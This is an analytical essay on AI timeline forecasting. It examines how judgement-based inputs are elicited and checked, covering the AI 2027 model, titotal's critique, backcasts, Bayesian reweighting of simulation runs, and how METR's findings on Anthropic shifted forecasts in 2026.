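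Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many have no such distribution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts of human-level machine intelligence that 289 researchers made in a survey begun in late 2019. Each researcher was asked either to name years for fixed probabilities or to give probabilities for fixed years, and those who named years gave timelines 57% shorter. An effect of that size turns a median of 60 years into one of 26. The framing of the question was the only significant predictor once the analysis included features of the survey itself. Without those features, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates seemed to expect human-level AI much sooner than those who had studied in North America.

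Part of the gap may come from the analysis. The fixed-year version asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, so any median more than 50 years away was extrapolated from a fitted curve.

The more recent *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) concerns a different milestone, AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The table gives the median answers.

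| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such AI exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Answers to the two versions of the question differ most for the distant future. Researchers gave either a 70% or a 90% chance by 2100, depending on the version. Members of the public gave a 60% chance by 2100 in one version and a 90% chance by 2075 in the other. A likely cause is that respondents who were asked for a year could not answer "never". The median member of the public put the chance of "never" at 25%, and someone who believes that cannot honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%.

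Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median date between the two framings (p = 0.88), but the 2019 survey had found a large one. A modeller therefore can't apply a standard correction for framing. They should ask each person both questions and have them resolve any conflict.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites the framing effects in the 2023 survey of AI researchers as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting artificial general intelligence. This inference is fair, but professional forecasters may be subject to the same effect. In August 2026, Halstead lowered his probabilities for fixed years, which delayed his 90th-percentile date by almost fifteen years. If he had adjusted the date directly, he might well have chosen a smaller delay.

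### What a justified input needs

A reader should be able to find five things beside a judgement-based input:

- a definition precise enough that two people who estimate the input are estimating the same quantity
- the evidence, and the direction in which each piece of it probably errs
- a reason for the shape and width of the distribution as well as for its median
- who made the judgement, and what they had already seen
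- what observation would change it, and by roughly how much

Kokotajlo's median of 2x for today's coding uplift is one of the more fully explained inputs in the August update, and it meets about half of these requirements.

The AI Futures Project defines uplift as the speedup that AI gives software engineers at leading AI companies. As with Anthropic's staff survey, this could mean that engineers work faster or that the company in effect has more of them. The forecasters had explained an earlier median, 1.6x, in the second way. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks count, although METR's staff survey showed that people give much higher figures for the speed of their tasks than for the value of their work. A tighter definition would be how many times its present number of engineers the company would need to produce code of equal value over the next three months without AI.

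The update's evidence is a strong point because it names its main sources and says that METR's trial probably errs on the low side and staff surveys on the high side. It would be stronger if it explained how much weight to give Kwa's July analysis of how much code Anthropic's staff produce. He found that, if each line is as good as it used to be, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Research includes much besides coding, so the uplift for coding would have to be higher. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

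The width of the distribution gets much less attention than its median. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, but the update gives no reason for a particular upper end or for the shape of the distribution between the two.

The update is unusually open about who made each judgement. It gives each forecaster's estimates separately and discloses that Lifland, who had estimated d blind, saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters, and that Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time. Readers can therefore tell that agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland on the doubling time counts for less than agreement between two people who made their estimates independently.

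The forecasters explain their revisions afterwards, but they do not say what would change their 2x estimate. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that they had lowered their median estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because METR's updated trend was faster. Stating in advance what would prompt a revision would be more useful, because readers could then check whether the forecasters respond to unwelcome evidence as readily as to welcome evidence. For example, Kokotajlo could say that he would lower his median to 1.5x if a randomised trial at a leading company, with no tasks held back, found a speedup below 1.3x.

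### Whether a good record carries over

Using Cooke's weights means assuming that people who do well on the calibration questions will also estimate the quantity of interest well. This is plausible for volcanologists, because both sets of questions are about volcanoes. It is less plausible in AI, where the questions that resolve soon are mostly about benchmarks, while the quantity of interest may be the uplift at which a company could dismiss its programmers.

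Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the median forecast was 88% and the final score was 81%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters underestimated the score by a larger margin, so no single correction would have fixed both errors. Some forecasters had expected a high score on SWE-bench because companies optimise their models for it and because scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's life. Such knowledge helps in forecasting benchmark scores but is of little use in forecasting when a company could do without programmers.

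METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how various test results would change their probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median probability would rise to 20.5% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters. Better-than-human scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would give them little new information, because many already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027.

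Excellent records in other fields may not transfer either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, badly underestimated spending on training runs.

A poor forecasting record is more informative than a good one. If only half of next year's benchmark scores fall within a forecaster's 80% intervals, that forecaster should probably widen all their other intervals, including those for inputs that nobody can check yet. A good record on the same questions would not show whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, because forecasters who disagree about that can make nearly identical predictions for the coming year.

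### The RE-Bench dispute

AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, which is about the level of the best humans and better than roughly 95% of human attempts. The best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6.

They fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, to the record scores over time:

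score = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here C is the ceiling, k is the steepness and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the score is approximately C·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early curve, so early data fit both about equally well. The critic titotal tried to estimate all the parameters from the scores alone, and the resulting curve implied that RE-Bench scores were already close to their ceiling. titotal did not believe this and presented it as proof that the ceiling cannot be estimated from such data.

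Lifland and Jurkovic had instead judged the ceiling themselves, giving it a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date by only about half a year. titotal objected that the ceilings they tried, 1.75 to 2.25, were all above the target of 1.5, and that AI would never reach the target if the ceiling were 1.4. With a ceiling of C, the curve takes ln(1.5/(C − 1.5))/k to rise from its midpoint to 1.5. That is 1.1/k for a ceiling of 2.0 and 1.8/k for one of 1.75, and it grows without limit as the ceiling approaches 1.5. METR's own estimates of the tasks' ceilings averaged 1.67, which is at the 9th percentile of Lifland and Jurkovic's distribution.

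Lifland replied that some estimate of the ceiling was better than none, and that a curve levelling off near 0.5 deserved no weight because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He is right to reject that curve, but his argument doesn't favour a ceiling of 2.0 over one of 1.67.

The fitted curve put saturation in 2026, but the simulation did not use that result. Each forecaster entered a separate distribution of dates.

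| Forecast of a score of 1.5 | Range | Probability in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | early 2026 to early 2027 | 80%, from uncertainty about the ceiling only |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 | 80% |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 | 80% |
| Metaculus, 13 forecasters | September 2026 to October 2027 | 50% |

Lifland widened the fitted curve's range because he thought the curve left out too much uncertainty. He generally defends adjusting fitted results by judgement, and in this case he has good reasons. The curve's original range reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the forecasters said it did not represent their beliefs. Using it unchanged would have meant treating the shape of the curve and the few scores behind it as certain.

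The published reason for the adjustments was that the curve probably overestimated progress slightly, since the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record. That reason supports later dates, but Jurkovic's interval starts and ends earlier than the curve's. He also gave a 90% chance by November 2026, far higher than the forecasters on Metaculus (2025), whose median was 31 March 2027. That median came from only thirteen people and could be wrong, but Jurkovic's dates still needed a separate justification.

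The write-up gave the dates the forecasters had entered in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal searched the code, found nothing that used the RE-Bench data, and at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, believing that the dates had been left out. titotal later added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still objected that the write-up implied that the simulation used the curve's output. A version of the write-up from before Lifland and Jurkovic's December 2025 edits shows the table and the one-sentence reason for the adjustments directly after the curve.

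In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project pointed out that the forecasters had different dates, which would have been impossible if the curve had supplied them. It also conceded that its explanation had not been fully clear, and said it had added a sentence stating that the curve informed the dates but was not their only source. A careful reader could have worked this out from the original, but because the method was named after benchmarks and showed a curve through real scores, a reader could just as easily have concluded that the starting date came from data.

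How openly the forecasters reported their estimates does not affect how well founded Jurkovic's dates were or how good Lifland's reasons were for a wider range. The forecasters could have shown the effect of their judgement by running the simulation twice, once with the curve's dates and once with their own, and publishing both results. They later agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had little point, attributed the step largely to a lack of time, and left it out of the AI Futures Model.

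## Checking the inputs against past and new data

Good elicitation makes a judged input easier to defend, but it cannot show that the input is right. Modellers can test many inputs by comparing what they imply about past years with the record, and can test them again as new measurements arrive every few months.

### Simulated histories

In a prior predictive check, the modeller draws inputs from their distributions, as in any Monte Carlo simulation, and works out what each run implies about quantities people could have measured. If many runs imply something very implausible, either an input distribution or the way the model combines the inputs is wrong.

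The uplift model is easy to check because its formula also works backwards. If uplift is u today and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, then uplift t months ago was

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(−t/D)

Kokotajlo's median estimates for August 2026 are an uplift of 2x and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1x. These imply an uplift of 1.08x in February 2025, which looks possible. A run that draws 4x and 7 months implies 1.5x on that date, around the time when METR's first trial found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. Those developers worked on open-source projects, not at an AI company, but the gap between 1.5x and the trial's result is too large to dismiss.

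An uplift of 4x today is believable if uplift has grown quickly, and a doubling time of 7 months is believable if today's uplift is modest. The implausible history comes from sampling the two independently, which lets a run combine a high uplift with slow growth. Excluding such runs would hardly move the median date, because the run here reaches 20x after 19 months, close to the central estimate of 21 months. The exclusion would, however, leave a larger share of very early and very late dates.

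A modeller should not use the same evidence both to set a model's inputs and to support the model. Kokotajlo relied partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, so reproducing their results would not support his model. If he narrowed his distributions to fit METR's trial, he could not later count the trial as new evidence for the model.

### Running AI 2027 backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past and compares the result with what happened. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation for AI 2027 began in 2025 and produced no values for earlier years until titotal ran it with negative time steps.

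The model multiplies the speed of research by a progress multiplier that rises as AI improves. The multiplier starts at about 1.1, because Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In titotal's backcast, the multiplier was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. It would also mean that research was little more than half as fast in 2022 as in 2025, whereas Jurkovic's guess implies that it was at least three quarters as fast.

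The AI Futures Project traced the problem to an error in the code that calculates how the multiplier grows from its starting value to its value when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's median for that later value was 8.5. The code made the whole multiplier grow by a constant ratio, from 1.1 to 8.5, but Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow this way, from 0.1 to 7.5. The original code stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which supports his account.

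The table assumes that the superhuman coder takes 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the median in this model.

| Months of progress from the start | Multiplier in the published code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The error made research too slow in the past and too fast in the forecast. Correcting it delayed the median date by nine months.

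The backcast revealed a fault that could be fixed in more than one way. If the equation stayed the same and the multiplier had to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, titotal calculated, it could reach only 1.17 by the time the superhuman coder arrived, so AI would barely speed up research. Lifland's correction fits the past about as well and keeps the multiplier of 8.5. He chose it on the intuition that doubling AI's contribution is about equally hard at every level, whether from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%.

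The project collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for older AI models before looking at the corrected backcast. The backcast fell within the estimates' range of uncertainty. But three of the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, and nobody had measured the multiplier, so the comparison mainly tests whether the model's output matches its makers' judgement.

The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for the mistakes they found. The changes they prompted, along with a few small ones by the forecasters, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project considers revisions of this size normal in a young field and notes that 30% is still substantial. Both points are fair, but the 27-month shift is nearly as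 large as the one produced by the widest range for any single input in the uplift model, and varying the inputs would not have revealed the error.

### How much a backcast should count

The correction also changed which growth curve fits the past better. OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, 58 months before the simulation starts, and METR's data give it an 80% time horizon of 2 seconds. If the doubling time is a constant 4.5 months, extrapolating back from 15 minutes gives GPT-3 a horizon of 0.12 seconds. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, past doublings were slower and the estimate is about 4 seconds, which is closer to METR's figure. Both estimates leave out AI's help with research, which was tiny in those years with the corrected multiplier. The uncorrected code slowed all past research, which made this difference hard to see.

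The forecasters do not treat this as evidence for superexponential growth, although it looks like good evidence. They say the improved fit was partly luck, because they had not run the backcast before publishing. They also distrust the earliest results, which come from a separate set of very short tasks, and think that GPT-3's true 80% horizon was essentially zero. If so, the data point that most favours the superexponential curve should count for little.

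More generally, they argue that the record is a single noisy trend with few data points, and that it joins three benchmarks with different kinds of task. The trend could also change. If progress sped up in 2024, a model that uses the new rate should miss the results from 2020, and its poor backcast would be little evidence of how accurate its forecast is.

A modeller who takes this position could excuse any failure by claiming that the trend has changed. The forecasters partly guard against this by discounting good fits as well as bad ones. They kept a 10% weight on subexponential growth although it backcasts badly, and they give the superexponential curve little credit for fitting well. They were stricter about the research multiplier because they had no reason to think its future behaviour would differ from its past behaviour. Simulations in their later model start in 2012, so every run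 includes a history that they can inspect.

Kwa adds that data from before 2025 cannot test how any model represents AI speeding up its own development, because AI automated too little research then. In the uplift model, for example, a doubling time of 3.5 months implies an uplift of 1.01x in August 2024, and one of 7 months implies 1.09x. METR's later trial, with more than 800 tasks, could not distinguish effects of that size from zero. Yet the two doubling times put the Automated Coder 15 and 30 months after August 2026, respectively.

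### Giving more weight to the runs that fit

When new data arrive, a modeller can use Bayes's theorem to reweight the existing simulated runs instead of choosing all the inputs again. Each run already contains a prediction of the new measurement, so the modeller can give more weight to the runs that predicted it well and less to the rest.

Take three runs of the uplift model that start at 2x in August 2026, end at 20x and have equal weights. Suppose a survey in January 2027 puts uplift at 3.5x, and the modeller thinks that the survey's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5x. Each run's new weight is proportional to

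e^(−(3.5 − prediction)² / (2 × 0.5²))

This gives 0.93, 0.61 and 0.23 for the three runs. Dividing each by their sum, 1.76, gives the new weights.

| Doubling time | Automated Coder | Predicted uplift, January 2027 | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 | 3.7x | 33% | 53% |
| 5 months | May 2028 | 3.0x | 33% | 34% |
| 7 months | February 2029 | 2.6x | 33% | 13% |

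The chance of an Automated Coder before 2028 rises from 33% to 53%. If the modeller trusted the survey less and set the standard deviation at 1x, the new weights would be 38%, 35% and 27%, and the survey would have little effect. Estimates of uplift in 2026 ranged from 1.04x to 12x, depending on who did the measuring and what they measured, so the size of the error is also an important judgement.

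The same arithmetic can make a model's output match someone's opinion. In August 2026 Halstead wanted a forecast for a milestone later than the Automated Coder, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Lifland and colleagues, he reweighted his runs to match his own distribution for the Automated Coder's arrival, without using any measurements. His distribution gave a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, while the model gave 70% and nearly 90%. Runs that reached the Automated Coder before 2030 therefore counted for about 0.86 of their original weight, those that reached it between the two dates kept their weight, and later ones counted roughly double.

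Reweighting also works badly when few runs resemble what happened. The August models gave a probability below 4% to an AI-driven speedup as large as the one forecasters inferred from METR's report in November. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would match, so the new forecast would depend almost entirely on the tails of the input distributions, which modellers usually think about least. In such a case, it is safer to reconsider the model than to reweight its runs.

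### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025, for different reasons. In December 2025 it moved them three to five years later, in large part because it changed how it modelled AI's effect on research, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from new data. METR's updated time horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued it. In response, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required time horizon from three years to one, a judgement prompted by Opus 4.6.

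A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. It starts from the 27-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and assumes each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, in line with Lifland's median for d. With Kokotajlo's old inputs, the AI reaches the required horizon in 47 months. The shorter doubling time, which came from METR's measurements, reduces this to 34 months. The lower requirement, which came from Kokotajlo's reaction to the new model, reduces it by only two more months, to 32. Lifland chose a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 from the same data, and this choice has a larger effect than the lower requirement, adding four months to the date.

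The August revision was smaller for Lifland, whose median moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than half a year, to November 2027. This time the forecasters had mainly changed their methods, using coding uplift and company revenue alongside time horizon and choosing weights for the three. They also clarified that their forecasts now assumed development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas their earlier documentation had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns. Some of them had ignored that allowance in practice, so it is hard to say how much the clarification moved the dates.

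The November 2026 revision came mostly from new evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The largest cause was METR's report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

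Forecasters still had to use judgement to decide how far to move. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi objects that forecasters should have moved earlier, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. The weaknesses of Anthropic's staff surveys gave the forecasters some reason to discount the company's statements about itself. In the terms of the three-run example, they assigned a larger error to Anthropic's figure than to METR's.

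### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo became more confident in August because estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement justifies less confidence if errors in the three methods have the same causes.

Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard deviation of 7 months. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the average has a standard deviation of 10.7 months, the same as for only 1.25 independent methods. Agreement between the methods is also less surprising when their errors are correlated, because they would tend to agree even on a wrong date.

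The three methods' dates are probably highly correlated, because the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. An error in the model's forecast of chip supply would therefore shift all three dates together. Two of the methods also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The revenue method assumes that revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points on the index, as it has so far. The forecasters used Anthropic's version of the index to lengthen the doubling time for uplift from two months to 3.5.

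Revenue is probably the most independent of the three, because it comes from customer payments rather than tests or surveys. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and the method leaves out both. Someone must then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo set the inputs for all three methods himself, without calculating the dates. Even so, someone who expects AI to automate coding soon may require only a short time horizon, a low uplift and a modest revenue, because all three choices reflect that expectation. Lifland used the same methods, and his final median was 26 months later. Part of that gap comes from adjustments he made outside the model, but it suggests that the choice of forecaster can matter more than the choice of method.

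Kokotajlo found further support by comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. He estimated that real progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true figure was 60%. Both dates come from dividing the scenario's time from April 2025 to the milestone, about 20 months, by the pace. Since Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, the 20 months are another of his judgements. A stronger test would have a different person apply each method, with none of them seeing the others' inputs until all had finished.

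### The score so far

One way to score AI 2027 is to compare the pace of actual progress with the pace it predicted. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because by August the forecasters had dropped some older predictions and split one measure into two.

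An average pace also doesn't show other kinds of error. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspect the survey was a poor choice, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but a test of a forecast is weaker if the forecasters replace the measure after seeing that the result contradicts their prediction.

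AI's effect on research shows how unstable such a score can be. In August the effect was well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. In November, after METR's report, Lifland wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right. AI improved in those three months, but much of the reversal came from better information about this effect, which nobody outside the companies could observe directly. Naam would score the scenario lower because he thinks AI's performance on real work at OpenAI and Google has fallen well behind it.

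Some other forecasters expected too little acceleration, the opposite of AI 2027's error. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. Greenblatt's forecast of at most 1.3x for 2026 was also too low if METR's central estimate is right.

The AI Futures Project's August models had made the same error, so averaging all these forecasts would not have removed it. None of these comparisons tests the project's thresholds for an Automated Coder, because no company had reported reaching that milestone.

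### When a fitted trend breaks

The fitted trend was also a source of error. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* explains that the trend gave a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours for the end of 2026, which its author raised to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours with almost eleven months of the year left. Growth from there would give about 39 hours by December even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, and about 70 hours at its estimate of 131 days, so the author's adjustment was in the right direction but much too small.

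The fit had averaged over two periods with different growth rates. METR's first report had only six data points suggesting faster progress since 2024, but later results confirmed it, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. The time horizon grew about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

Anthropic's benchmark scores broke from their earlier trend too. A forecaster who extended the rate of progress from before October 2025 would have expected about half the progress METR measured over the following year. More data from the earlier period would only have made the forecaster more confident in that estimate.

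The break in the trend was hard to see from outside the company. thezvi points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

The usual interval around a fitted trend reflects noise in the measurements and is valid only if the trend continues. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, twelve doublings of the time horizon take 4.3 years, or 3.5 to 5.3 years across its interval of 107 to 161 days. If the rate of progress doubled after the first year, an increase about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, the same twelve doublings would take 2.7 years, well below that range. A modeller can include this possibility by letting the trend change in some of the runs, but must then judge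 how often it changes and by how much.

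## Whether to publish a single distribution

Forecasters have erred in both directions, yet most still publish a single distribution. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast gave a definite probability for every date, and by November he had moved to much earlier dates. Some critics think nobody should plan around such forecasts. Others accept that people need them but would draw the distribution by hand, or publish a set of distributions instead of one.

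### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's critique of AI 2027 ends by applying a standard from physics, that a model should have strong conceptual reasons behind it or a record of matching existing data before people base decisions on it. titotal thinks the AI 2027 model had neither. titotal objects to presenting a toy model as rigorous research and attaching it to a story that goes viral, though not to toy models or science-fiction stories themselves, and had seen people base life decisions on the result.

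The best argument for this position is that a forecast can mislead by looking exact. A casual reader who sees the data, graphs and simulations may assume that evidence settled the answer. titotal thinks that even AI 2027's very wide distributions understate the uncertainty, and that precise yearly forecasts would leave people unprepared when events turn out stranger than they imagined. titotal therefore declined to offer a rival model, and instead advised looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast proved wrong.

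The AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but doubts that anyone can follow it without a forecast. Lifland gives the example of a person considering law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. The person might put the chance of AGI before graduation at 10% and still decide to go. Someone who enrols because AGI is too speculative to consider is acting as if it were far away, and someone who avoids costly commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if it could be near.

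Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" could describe very different beliefs. One person might mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years, which puts the chance within ten years at 1%. Another might give some weight to the views of AI company leaders, whose timelines are often short. If that person gave a fifth of the weight to a view with an 80% chance within ten years, and the rest to the flat distribution, the chance would be about 17%, and they would need different plans from the first person.

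titotal also holds beliefs that affect the date. The critique ends with confidence that a "software-only singularity" will not work, meaning that AI will not keep improving itself ever faster without more hardware. That belief makes early dates less likely, whether or not anyone puts a number on it. METR's estimate that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration at Anthropic makes this confidence harder to defend, although an acceleration may still run out.

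Lifland's argument shows that a person needs some view of the timeline, but not that a particular model will improve it. Critics found errors in AI 2027's simpler model that had made its median more than two years too early, and a reader with no model might have made a better forecast. The AI Futures Project offers only a "best guess" that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

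Kokotajlo's own experience is one small piece of evidence for trusting intuition. In December 2025 he noticed that the model's dates were later than he expected from the previous five years of progress. He had learned to trust his intuition over the past decade, but he decided it was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. By November 2026 he expected AI to make human researchers obsolete in 2027, so his earlier intuition now looks more accurate than the model, although that milestone has not arrived.

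A physicist's standard may also be too strict for this subject. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal's demand for a close match with past data goes too far in several places. People who waited for a well-validated model of AGI might have to wait until AGI existed.

Some plans need only a rough forecast. In November 2026, thezvi put the chance of an AI in 2027 that could fully automate AI research at a little under 50%. He rejected any plan that needs more time than that or has no fallback if progress takes longer. Readers can accept this advice without knowing the median, but they have to believe that both fast and slower progress are realistic.

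### Drawing the forecast by hand

In June 2025, dynomight suggested that when a forecast depends mostly on judgement, the forecaster could simply draw it. On this view, a simulation is worth building when the subject follows well-understood rules and those rules have complicated consequences. The climate meets both conditions, but the number of countries with nuclear weapons does not, because a model would have to cover most of world politics. An experienced forecaster might note that the number has risen by nine in 80 years, guess about 18 for 2105, and adjust from there.

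According to dynomight, AI 2027's simpler model mostly forecasts how fast one line on a graph will rise, and nobody knows a rule for that line except that it will probably go up. The mathematics may even make the forecast look weaker than it is, because critics can find errors in the equations that are no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

dynomight plotted the time horizons of past AI models, drew 50 curves by hand to represent plausible futures, and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year.

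| Time horizon | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that reach it by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The last column shows that a hand-drawn forecast also needs careful arithmetic. Only 54% of the curves reach ten years by 2050, yet the 90th percentile is 2045, so the percentiles must leave out the curves that never reach ten years. This also explains why the 10th percentile is earlier for ten years than for one year. Of the 50 curves, 27 reach ten years, so the median of all 50 is roughly the date when the 25th curve does so. That date is after 2045, at least seven years later than the median in the table.

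Breaking a forecast into separate inputs is meant to make a forecaster's views more consistent, but when it fails to, it can still help critics find the contradictions. In the second AI 2027 model, the forecasters expected time horizons to double about every 3 months once AI had saturated RE-Bench, compared with 4.5 months at the time of writing. They chose the shorter time partly because superexponential growth would have sped up the doublings by then. As titotal points out, they also used the 3-month figure in the exponential runs, where the doubling time should not change. A set of hand-drawn curves could depend on the same mistake without anyone noticing.

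Separate inputs also help readers see why two forecasters disagree. Drawn curves show only where a forecaster expects the trend to go, so dynomight's claim that drawing makes assumptions completely legible is too strong. If two people draw different curves, readers can't tell whether they disagree about computing power, algorithms or the difficulty of long tasks. dynomight does draw the curves before applying a threshold, which usefully separates the two. Lifland and Jurkovic could therefore have shared the same 50 curves, even though their required horizons differed about 80-fold.

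The clearest advantage of a model is that forecasters can use it to update on new evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their August model in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7x, the figure they inferred from METR's report. In those runs, the median date for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. Dynomight could not have filtered time horizon curves this way, because they contain no such speedup. Even if the curves had included one, at most two of 50 would have remained, because the most aggressive August forecast had given the observed speedup a probability below 4%.

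dynomight's objection is therefore strong against a model with one main variable and weaker against the later AI Futures Model. That model has separate inputs for computing power, research staff and algorithms, much as dynomight said a mechanistic model should. But its rules are still poorly understood, so it meets only one of dynomight's two conditions.

### Adjustments outside the model

Forecasters who use a model still have to decide how much to trust it. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He published a median of mid-2032 and an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, whereas the model's 90th percentile was 2062. The AI Futures Project says he made the change mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because it assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. Lifland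 guessed that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later.

The second reason, a shortage of data, is better than the first because a shortage would delay progress, which supports a later date. An undiscovered mistake could make the forecast too early or too late, so by itself it supports a wider distribution with the same centre. To justify a later median from the first reason, Lifland would need evidence that mistakes usually make forecasts too early.

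Past mistakes have gone in both directions. Corrections to the AI 2027 model moved its dates later, but the AI Futures Project cites Davidson's model, in which corrected inputs moved the date from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also cites Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 needs. Kokotajlo thought this far too high, and an error of that kind makes AI seem further away. Lifland's adjusted distribution gave the Automated Coder only about a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Eleven months after the adjustment, he expected the more demanding milestone of making human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027.

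Lifland adjusted the period after the Automated Coder in the opposite direction. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of it from 43% to 60%, because the model left out AI's help with making chips and with the wider economy. A reader told only that he had "adjusted for missing factors" could not tell which way either date had moved.

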